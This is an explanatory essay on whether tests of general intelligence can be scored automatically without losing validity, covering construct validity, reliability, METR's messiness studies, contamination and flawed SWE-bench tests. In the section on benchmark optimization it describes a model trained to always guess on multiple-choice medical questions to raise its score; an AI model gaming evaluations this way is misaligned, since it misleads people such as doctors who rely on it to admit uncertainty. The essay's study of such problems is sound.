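# Can tests of general intelligence be made easy to score without losing what matters?

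## Why general intelligence is hard to put into a benchmark

Researchers compare AI systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Anyone can run two systems on the same tasks and see which does better. Some work fits this form easily. Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on orders that include a gift card. A programmer can write a unit test, a short program that places such an order and checks that the total is correct. An AI system then edits the faulty code, and the result either passes the test or fails. Now suppose the same shop is deciding whether to sell subscriptions, drop a feature that few customers use, or spend the year making its pages load faster. A good answer depends on what customers would put up with, what the engineers can build, and what rivals are planning. Two sensible managers could disagree today and still disagree in two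 years, because nobody gets to see how the rejected options would have turned out.

People who talk about general intelligence usually mean the ability to make product decisions at least as much as the ability to fix bugs. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) also point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that there is no agreed definition of general intelligence from which to build a test. But bug fixing is far easier to benchmark than product decisions, and this affects what the field knows about its own systems.

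### What a benchmark needs

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. To be useful, a benchmark needs a stated goal for each task and repeatable conditions, with the same files, tools and time limit for every system. The scoring rule must produce the same result whoever applies it. There must also be many tasks, because a single success may be luck. A system that can solve half of all bugs has an even chance of scoring 100% on a test of one bug, but on a test of a hundred it will nearly always score between 40% and 60%.

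Comparisons are unreliable without these conditions. If one system advised a shop with an obvious problem and another advised a shop with a hard one, the difference in results is weak evidence about the systems. Extrapolating from 30% last year and 60% this year also assumes that the tasks and the scoring rule stayed the same. Even then, total scores can mislead. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with newer models on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, where the newer models scored markedly higher. The totals alone don't show how much of the rise reflects real ability and how much reflects contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data.

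The same conditions also determine which tasks researchers study. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, one of the broadest collections of its kind. They left out benchmarks that needed human graders, so that they could automate the scoring, and benchmarks that took more than a single exchange with the model, to save computing. Most teams would have made the same sensible choices, but they mean that even a large study of what benchmarks measure covers only those that are easier to score and run.

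### Legible tasks

The political scientist James C. Scott called things "legible" when an outsider can count and compare them. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) begins with the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where the crown's interest was almost entirely in one number, the yearly revenue from timber. To estimate it, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of colored nails, one color for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree and worked out the number of each size from the nails left in the boxes. Mathematicians calculated the wood in a standard tree of each size, and foresters could then use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest. The tables left out the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and the grazing between the trunks. Scott accepts that virtually all analysis needs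 some simplification, and that only this narrow view let a forester take in the entire forest at once.

A task is legible if someone can state its goal, its conditions and what counts as success fully enough for a stranger or a program to run and score it. The tax bug is legible, but the product decision mostly isn't.

Psychologists drew a similar distinction when they asked what intelligence tests leave out. Ulric Neisser in the 1970s, and Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg in the 1980s, contrasted the problems on these tests with those of ordinary life. *Scientific Intelligence*, an article on how scientists solve problems, summarizes the contrast. Academic problems are well-defined, are set by someone else and include all the necessary information, whereas practical problems are poorly defined, may lack information needed for a solution, and allow many different solutions. Converting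 miles to kilometers is well-defined, but much of the work in the product decision is finding out what the problem is. In *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, Sternberg and Karami (2021) criticize much research on intelligence for using abstract problems far removed from everyday demands. They also reject as circular the old definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test. Defining general intelligence in AI as a high score on some list of benchmarks is circular in the same way.

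Some ill-defined tasks are still easy to score, though, and benchmark builders can use these. For example, "Make this program run faster" leaves the method entirely open and may demand invention, but a grader can score the result with almost no judgement by timing the program. Tasks are hardest to benchmark when both the method and the goal are open.

The rest of Scott's story also bears on benchmarks. Once the foresters had learned to count the forest, they began to grow one that was easier to count. They cleared the underbrush and planted single species, mostly Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first generation grew very well and reversed the decline in the wood supply. The damage became clear only after about a century, when many second-generation stands did much worse.

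Economists know a related pattern as Goodhart's law. In work on monetary policy in the 1970s, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Bug-fixing scores may track broad skill well among systems that nobody tuned for bug fixing, but once developers train for the score, it can rise while the broader skill stays the same. Developers are tempted to do this because benchmarks set the direction for research, as Bean, Hafner and colleagues observe in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. AI developers can discover the problem sooner than the Prussians, who had to wait eighty years for a crop. If a model scores well but disappoints its users, this can become clear within weeks, provided that somebody looks at more than the scores.

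### What a score means

Nobody can observe "broader skill" directly, just as a psychologist can't observe anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called this kind of attribute a construct, which the tester postulates and assumes will show in test performance.

Many tests can be validated without a theory of the quality they measure. An employer who hires with a block-stacking test only needs the score to predict how well people work later, which the employer can check. A typing test for typists samples the job itself, so it measures the relevant skill directly. Cronbach and Meehl argued that construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures the intended quality, has to be investigated when no outcome or body of tasks is accepted as fully adequate to define that quality. This applies to general intelligence because nobody can list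 all the tasks it covers, and no single outcome settles how much of it a system has. The evidence that a test measures it therefore has to be indirect. Scores should correlate with the things that a theory of general intelligence predicts, and not with things the theory treats as unrelated.

Validity is how far such evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. In their primer on measurement theory in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) stress that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, never of the test by itself. Scores on the same benchmark can be strong evidence of skill at fixing small bugs in code but weak evidence of general intelligence.

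The primer also describes two threats to validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick named. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as a software benchmark does if it includes bug fixes but no product decisions. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Bean and colleagues point out that many benchmarks require answers in a strict data format called JSON, so a model that handles JSON poorly can appear unable to do tasks it can do well.

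Both threats are hard to assess when the construct is vague, as it often is. Bean and colleagues reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Desai and colleagues looked for the effects of this vagueness in the scores. If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge measure different things, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. In a subset of tests covering reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer-and-scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

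A benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures. BBQ, for example, is a benchmark for social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not say. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy rankings on BBQ resemble those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Correlations like these cannot show which test is at fault.

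Tidiness is not a defect in a test, as Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer shows. People first knew temperature as a feeling of hot and cold, which has no obvious connection with a rising column of mercury. But the thermometer's readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and it revealed regularities that touch could not, such as the steady melting point of a substance. Eventually a theory of heat explained why it worked. By then people trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first checked it against. A tidy benchmark could earn the same trust, but it would need the same kind of record, and much of that record would be agreement with the rough human judgements it is supposed to replace.

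### The cost of noise

Those rough judgements have a serious weakness of their own, which is that they are unreliable. Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different raters, runs or tasks of the same kind. Classical test theory, the standard account, treats each observed score as a true score plus an error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores. At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation in scores between systems is noise.

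Noise hides relationships that really exist. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked this out in 1904, in a passage that the textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* quotes: since observers see only approximations of two quantities, the correlation they find is an "attenuated" version of the real one. In modern form:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability × outcome reliability)

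The outcome is whatever the test should predict, such as how useful a system is over a year in a company. The true correlation is the one we would see if test scores and outcomes were measured without error. A correlation is how much two quantities vary together, divided by their spreads. Random errors widen the spreads without changing how much the quantities vary together, so the measured correlation is weaker than the true one.

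A test that is hard to score reliably can still predict an outcome better than one that is easy to score. In an invented example, the outcome is usefulness at work, which is itself hard to judge and has a reliability of 0.6. A test consisting of one realistic product decision, graded by experts, has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome but a reliability of only 0.5. A test of bug fixes has a true correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.95. The observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or 0.44, for the product decision and 0.5 × √(0.95 × 0.6), or 0.38, for the bug fixes.

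Averaging more tasks improves the measurement further. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of *k* comparable tasks, each with reliability *r*, has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Four messy tasks, each with a reliability of 0.5, have a combined reliability of 2 / 2.5, or 0.8, which raises the observed correlation to 0.55.

| Test | True correlation | Test reliability | Observed correlation |
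|---|---|---|---|
| One messy task | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Tidy test | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Four messy tasks, averaged | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Messy tasks without limit | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Tidy tasks without limit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.39 |

Adding more tasks reduces noise in a test's results, but it doesn't make the test more relevant. The tidy test is already almost as good as more tasks can make it, since another ten thousand bugs would raise it only from 0.38 to 0.39.

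However, messy tasks take more work to add. Another bug takes some computing time, while another product decision requires a new scenario and several more hours from people who know the business. Four tasks may also be too few. Peh and colleagues report that in performance assessments of people, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so a dependable score requires many tasks. The messy test is also not always better. If its reliability were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a single task would show a correlation of 0.34, which is lower than the correlation for the bug fixes.

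Noise in the outcome does the same damage, and improving the test can't fix it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used a survey with 45,796 ratings by workers of AI answers to workplace tasks to check whether AI models could stand in for the workers as graders. Only one worker rated each answer. In the paper's test data, the estimated reliability of the average rating for each occupation was about 0.09. A grader that knew the true average for every occupation would therefore correlate with the observed averages at only about 0.30, the square root of that reliability, and might look like a poor grader.

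### When higher reliability makes a test worse

The formula supports raising reliability wherever possible only as long as the true correlation stays fixed, and some ways of raising reliability lower it. Past some point, a more reliable test can therefore be less valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the idea through earlier work. In 1945, Harold Gulliksen recommended making a test reliable by choosing items that correlate highly with one another and are all of about the same, middling difficulty. A year later, Ledyard Tucker considered the extreme case. If such items were perfectly reliable, each person would pass all of them or none, so the only possible scores would be full marks and zero. A benchmark made of a hundred near-copies of the gift-card bug would behave much like this.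 Its results would hardly change from one run to the next, but they would not distinguish a barely competent system from a brilliant one.

Similar items also cover a narrower range. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on how psychologists build questionnaires, criticizes choosing items by how well they agree with the rest, and notes that a coefficient of internal agreement is often the only evidence of quality that authors report. In the invented example, suppose the builders start with a set of messy tasks with reliability 0.8 and drop the ones on which graders disagree. Reliability rises to 0.95, and the test looks better to the builders because that is the only statistic they track. But if the dropped tasks were the most open-ended, the true correlation might fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and the observed correlation from 0.55 to 0.45.

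In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) agreed that the paradox is real but found that it covers a smaller range of cases with a suitable correlation coefficient. He thought many people greatly exaggerated its extent in actual testing. His point concerned the statistical effect in aptitude and achievement tests, where the subject matter is fairly settled, so it is less reassuring for someone deciding which parts of "general intelligence" to leave out. The paradox also doesn't justify careless grading, because the more pressing problem for most messy tests is still too little reliability.

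Scoring a task consistently therefore doesn't guarantee that the score measures what the testers wanted to know. Testers could make the product decision easy to score by listing five possible features, asking the AI system to pick one, and marking it right if it picks the one the company's managers chose. A program could grade a thousand such items in a minute, with no disagreement. But the system would no longer have to think of the options or notice that all five were bad, and a high score would show only that it agrees with managers who may have been wrong.

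## What is lost when a real task becomes a test item

Turning the product decision into a multiple-choice question removed most of what made it hard. The tax bug loses less when it becomes a benchmark item, but fixing it at the shop involved more than a unit test covers. Suppose it starts with an email from an angry customer. The programmer who looks after the checkout code remembers a similar fault and guesses where the error is. She asks the accountant whether the shop owes tax when it sells a gift card or when someone spends it. A colleague is rewriting the payment page that week, so they agree on who will change which files. The holiday sale starts on Friday, and she has to choose between a quick patch and a proper repair. Afterwards someone has to find the customers who paid too much, refund them and apologize.

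### From job to test item

A benchmark builder has to write out a task's context, because someone new to the code doesn't know what its regular programmers know. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of how much this knowledge matters in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They compared outside contractors with staff on five issues from code the staff maintained at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. Five issues are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a benchmark compares AI systems with a capable newcomer rather than the person who would normally do the job.

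Turning a real task into a test item also removes the other people involved. The builder writes the accountant's answer into the instructions and leaves out the colleague with the payment page. The builder then copies the code as it stood on one day, so nothing changes unless the AI system changes it, and breaking the copy costs nobody any money. None of the tasks in METR's 2025 paper involved working with or against other people or AI agents, and very few had a penalty for a single mistake.

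Next, the builder sets the goal by telling the system to produce correct totals, so the system never has to choose between the patch and the repair. Finally, the builder drops whatever a program can't score, which here means the refunds, the apology and perhaps whether the next programmer will understand the new code.

These cuts are needed to give two systems the same task, but together they leave out part of the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether benchmarks for AI agents sample the whole of an ability or mainly the part that suits automatic scoring.

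Tidying a task does not always make it easier for an AI system. In one of METR's tasks, the system had to find a fact from "the AR report" in a folder of documents. OpenAI's o1 model succeeded 34% of the time. METR then gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped naming the report in the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. This is only one task, but it shows that people's sense of what makes a task messy can be a poor guide to what makes it hard for a model.

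### METR's sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how messy their tasks were. They used HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take an expert about eight hours. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of sixteen features each task had, and the task's messiness score was the total.

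| Aspect of the task | Features that add a point |
|---|---|
| Origin | A real problem or a whole real job, without deliberate simplification |
| Limits and mistakes | A scarce resource; no easy way back to the start; likely mistakes that permanently lower the score |
| Surroundings | An environment that changes by itself; effects that are hard to trace to their causes |
| Goal and scoring | Scoring that is not purely automatic; unstated requirements for a useful result; unclear scoring criteria; no ready-made way to check the answer |
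| Other agents | Opponents that exploit weaknesses; coordination in real time |
| Knowledge | Information the system must seek out; an unusual situation that adds much of the difficulty |
| The system itself | A need to modify itself or its tools; a need to improve its own general performance |

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

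Messier tasks also tend to take longer, so comparing success rates alone would mix the effect of messiness with that of length. Kwa and colleagues therefore compared each HCAST task's success rate with the rate they would expect from the time people needed for it. On average, one more point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8.1%. The paper describes this comparison once as a difference and once as a proportion, so for a task with an expected success rate of 50%, one extra point could mean a rate of either about 42% or about 46%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain.

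AI models improved at much the same rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves over roughly two years from January 2023. Kwa and colleagues saw no sign that progress on the messier tasks had slowed or stopped.

This finding counts against the sceptical view that AI systems were improving only on the neatest problems. But even the messier tasks were quite tidy. All of them were scored automatically, so a feature like "scoring that is not purely automatic" could hardly vary, and none involved a colleague or a customer. Similar progress on tasks with two and six messy features is weak evidence about a job with twelve. Kwa and colleagues designed the comparison to detect large differences, and accept that progress could still be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's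 job. Epoch AI, a research group that documented a recent acceleration on several measures of AI capability, similarly warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

The level of success matters as well as the trend. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin sees a strong case for making this the main result, because these tasks are more realistic. However, they are also longer on average, which probably explains some of the low success rate. The result also covers only models up to early 2025, so it is little evidence of what current models can do.

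A later analysis of METR's data looked for the features that make AI agents much better at some tasks than others. The analyst had GPT-5.4 explore each task and mark about 25 features as present or absent. These features included how easily an agent could check its own score, how closely the task resembled typical training tasks, and whether it required new ideas. The analyst then looked at how much better or worse four more recent models did on each task than its length would predict.

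The result was mostly null. The three features the analyst had chosen in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In a wider list, only one feature reached statistical significance, and only barely, on one of three measures. That feature was whether a system could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. The analyst still believes that AI ability is uneven, and attributes the null result mostly to the method and the narrow range of tasks, nearly all of which were gradable software problems. That seems reasonable, since a study of tidy tasks is unlikely to detect the effects of messiness. But the result also means that there is no reliable way to predict how well a system would do a job from its benchmark score and a count of the job's messy features.

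### Precise enough to optimize for

Turning a job into a test item also makes it easier to train for. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that specifying a task precisely enough for a benchmark also makes it precise enough for developers to optimize for.

Developers improve a model's performance on such tasks mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. This requires tasks that can restart from the same state and a scoring rule that works without a person, both of which a benchmark builder also has to produce. To improve a model's score on the tax bug, a developer could collect thousands of faults from other shops' code, write a test for each, and train the model on them. Kapoor and colleagues note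 that some leading evaluation platforms already double as training platforms.

METR (2026) notes, in discussing the limits of its own measurements, that anything a program can grade can become a training task. To avoid overstating real-world performance at all, a test builder would therefore have to create tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which METR admits is hard.

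Developers can do this without seeing any test items. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the HCAST paper describes every task in the collection, so a developer could generate similar tasks or pay a data company to write them. This doesn't show that any developer has done so. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a similar suspicion that developers select training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench, a test that uses faults from public software projects.

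Sometimes test items leak, either word for word or in close paraphrase. Witkin reports that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used in its 2025 paper. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A public solution doesn't prove that a model memorized it, and METR keeps most of its task content private to reduce the risk. But if models did memorize some solutions, their scores would be too high on only those tasks, which would make the total hard to interpret.

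There is better evidence that problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, leaked into training data, because models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, consider contamination the likely reason. They also warn that a benchmark can lose value even when everyone acts in good faith. Researchers who try many training methods and keep the ones that raise a score gradually fit their methods to that benchmark, even if no model trains on its questions.

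Good faith is also hard for outsiders to check. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, and then advertised its o3 model with the results. OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept the funding secret until the model was announced, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of the score could not have known there was a reason to question it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

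The argument that benchmarks invite optimization is convincing, but it isn't enough to determine how inflated any particular score is. Training on similar tasks can teach a real skill. If practice on ten thousand bugs makes a model better at finding faults in any program, its higher score on the tax bug reflects a real improvement. The gain is misleading only if it is limited to tasks of the same form. Kapoor and colleagues describe a model that learns to always guess on multiple-choice medical questions. This raises its accuracy on the exam, but a doctor asking for advice would be worse off with a confident guess than with an admission of uncertainty. Writing new exam questions would expose memorized answers but not this problem, because guessing would work just as well on the new questions.

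### When benchmarks understate ability

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that benchmarks can make AI systems look worse than they are, partly because large tasks are expensive to run. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer, at a cost of about $20,000. At that price, running a benchmark of a hundred such tasks once on one model would cost $2 million. Benchmark builders therefore choose smaller tasks and set lower budgets, although some systems would do better with more time and computing. METR's 2025 results suggest there was room to spend more, since in over 80% of successful runs the AI system cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have earned for the same work.

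Obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested can also lower scores. A system may know how to complete a purchase but fail because a website limits how many requests it accepts or asks visitors to prove that they are human. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, people had to step in five times, four times because of app publishing rules or a crash in the supporting software and once because the agent made a mistake. Nobody can step in like this across hundreds of benchmark runs, so the same agent might have failed in a benchmark.

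Whether such failures should count depends on what someone wants to know. A government that wants early warning of what AI could soon do should care about the best result a system can achieve with a large budget and some help. A shop owner who wants to leave the system alone with the checkout code should count every crash and blocked login, because these will happen at the shop too. The same score can be too low for the government and too high for the shop owner, so adding a standard allowance for error wouldn't correct it for both.

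### Can a set of tasks stand for everything?

Besides turning each task into a test item, builders have to decide which tasks to include. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset, however large, can measure general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

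Researchers treated success on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a group of English-language tasks, as progress toward general vision and general language understanding. But GLUE's creators began with about thirty suggestions from an informal survey of colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The chosen tasks all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Microsoft nevertheless described a model that beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021 as "an important milestone toward general AI."

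Being finite is not, on its own, a strong objection to a benchmark, because finite samples often represent much larger groups. A pollster can estimate the opinions of a hundred million voters by asking a thousand of them. Similarly, if someone draws 400 tasks at random from a large population and a system attempts each once, the standard error of its success rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. This hardly depends on whether the population contains ten thousand tasks or ten billion.

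But a pollster has a defined population and a method of choosing people from it. The online shop could do the same by listing every fault its programmers fixed last year and drawing some at random. Nobody has such a list for language understanding or general intelligence. This is the stronger part of the argument by Raji and colleagues, who describe the tasks in general benchmarks as samples of convenience.

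When METR (2026) updated its tasks, it thought the new collection was better but probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks. As a result, the new collection measures a slightly different trend. Coverage is also uneven across the field. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks contain, searched a database of 70,000 test examples. For most abilities, some aspects were heavily over-represented and others almost absent.

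Even with a perfect list, builders would have to leave out tasks they can't score. Suppose the shop draws its sample at random from everything its staff did last year, but can turn only 40% of the tasks into test items. An AI system succeeds on 80% of those. Its success rate on the whole year's work could be anywhere from 32%, if it fails all the other tasks, to 92%, if it succeeds on all of them. Testing more of the scorable tasks would not narrow this range. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench, has a similar limitation. Its tasks come from real software projects, but its builders kept only those that were well specified and that a program could check.

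Sampling therefore works best for a limited claim, such as how often a system can fix the shop's scorable bugs. Raji and colleagues would mostly agree, since they recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and context. They object to inferring general ability from such a set. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) accepts that nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task, and tries to measure underlying abilities instead. But that approach requires a theory of which abilities each task needs. *Position* (2025) criticizes the frequent use of large mixed benchmarks such as MMLU to judge general intelligence without such a theory.

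### What benchmark papers report

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often benchmark builders address these problems in their papers. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and recorded how each one defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

About 22% of the papers didn't define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the others used a contested definition. About 47% gave no evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, even though an argument that its tasks resembled real ones would have counted. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

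The review also shows how much benchmark builders rely on tasks that are easy to get and score. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, while 13% used human ratings. Only 17% included tasks sampled at random from a defined set, and about 39% relied at least partly on readily available material. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a math competition that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger ones.

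These figures describe what authors reported, so a benchmark may still be valid even if its paper gives no justification. Many of the judgements were also difficult. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and these may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues think a simple, automatically scored benchmark can be good. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school math, despite the likely contamination. Its creators wrote new problems, explained what they wanted to measure and let their model use a calculator, so that arithmetic slips would not hide its reasoning. Bean and colleagues are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

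## What automatic scoring catches and misses

In automatic scoring, a program decides whether a piece of work is good enough, without anyone judging it at the time. SWE-bench, the best-known example in software, uses issues (written reports of a fault or a missing feature) that programmers had already resolved in twelve open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. An AI system gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the system has fixed the issue. The second set passed before the fix and should still pass if nothing else has broken. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

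For the tax bug, the issue text would be the customer's complaint. The first set of tests would cover orders with gift cards, and the second would check ordinary orders and discounts. Running the tests again takes almost no effort.

But the tests can accept bad work. Suppose the system's fix works for orders with one gift card but still charges tax twice on orders with two. The fix will pass if no test places an order with two. The tests can also reject good work, for example because they require the new code to have a particular name that the issue never mentioned. Accepting bad work raises scores and rejecting good work lowers them, so a total can look about right even when the tests give the wrong result on many individual tasks.

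### Passing the tests and being usable

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic test results with human review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the people who maintain the projects between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests that came with the original human changes 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be added to the project's code without substantial extra work.

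Eleven of those changes had failed the tests, so the four that passed are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and two were hard to read or maintain. One did not correctly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing change so that it could be used, about a third of the time that the maintainers had spent on an average task.

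One of the tasks shows why tests miss such problems. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, some of which computers store as several characters. Most of the maintainers' 26 tests run the function on a text and compare its output with the correct piece, which a program can do perfectly. It's much harder to write a test of whether the documentation would help a programmer who has never used the function.

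Four changes is a very small sample, and METR's staff estimated the repair times themselves instead of asking the maintainers. The two projects also have unusually high standards, which large projects with hundreds of contributors need. A team writing a small program for its own use might have accepted some of the changes.

In March 2026, METR ran a larger study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as full marks. If they accepted a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

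After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style or the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to cover. But they also rejected changes that broke other code or failed to fix the issue, which are faults tests are supposed to catch.

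The adjustment is imperfect because maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes, which would have raised the 68% and made the AI models look worse by comparison. However, METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing changes in the August study. The human fixes in the March study were also smaller, averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the August study. These differences probably explain much of why about half of the passing changes survived review in March and none did in August.

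METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The study also gives only weak evidence that the maintainers' scores are rising more slowly than the test scores. The difference was about 10 points a year, but it shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

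### Tests that reject good work

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found valid ones for only one issue. OpenAI looked where this error was more likely, in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

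In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too strict about how to solve the problem. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of code show more information about the code's data. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer wrote for this, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so many correct solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that weren't in the task description. One description covered a single fault in a math function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults and the tests checked all of them.

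The results from METR and OpenAI are compatible. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing and counted the tests that could reject a correct change, whereas METR counted the changes that had failed but deserved to pass. A change that fails a flawed test may still be bad, so the two counts can differ.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed only these would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures could have been caused by faulty tests. The audit provides little evidence about tests that are too lax, because lax tests are easy to pass and OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

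Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the idea that this option might have appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software being changed, so the model evidently had some information about the real change. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

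Leaked solutions are especially harmful when tests are too strict. A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the name that the hidden tests require, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix has to guess it. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

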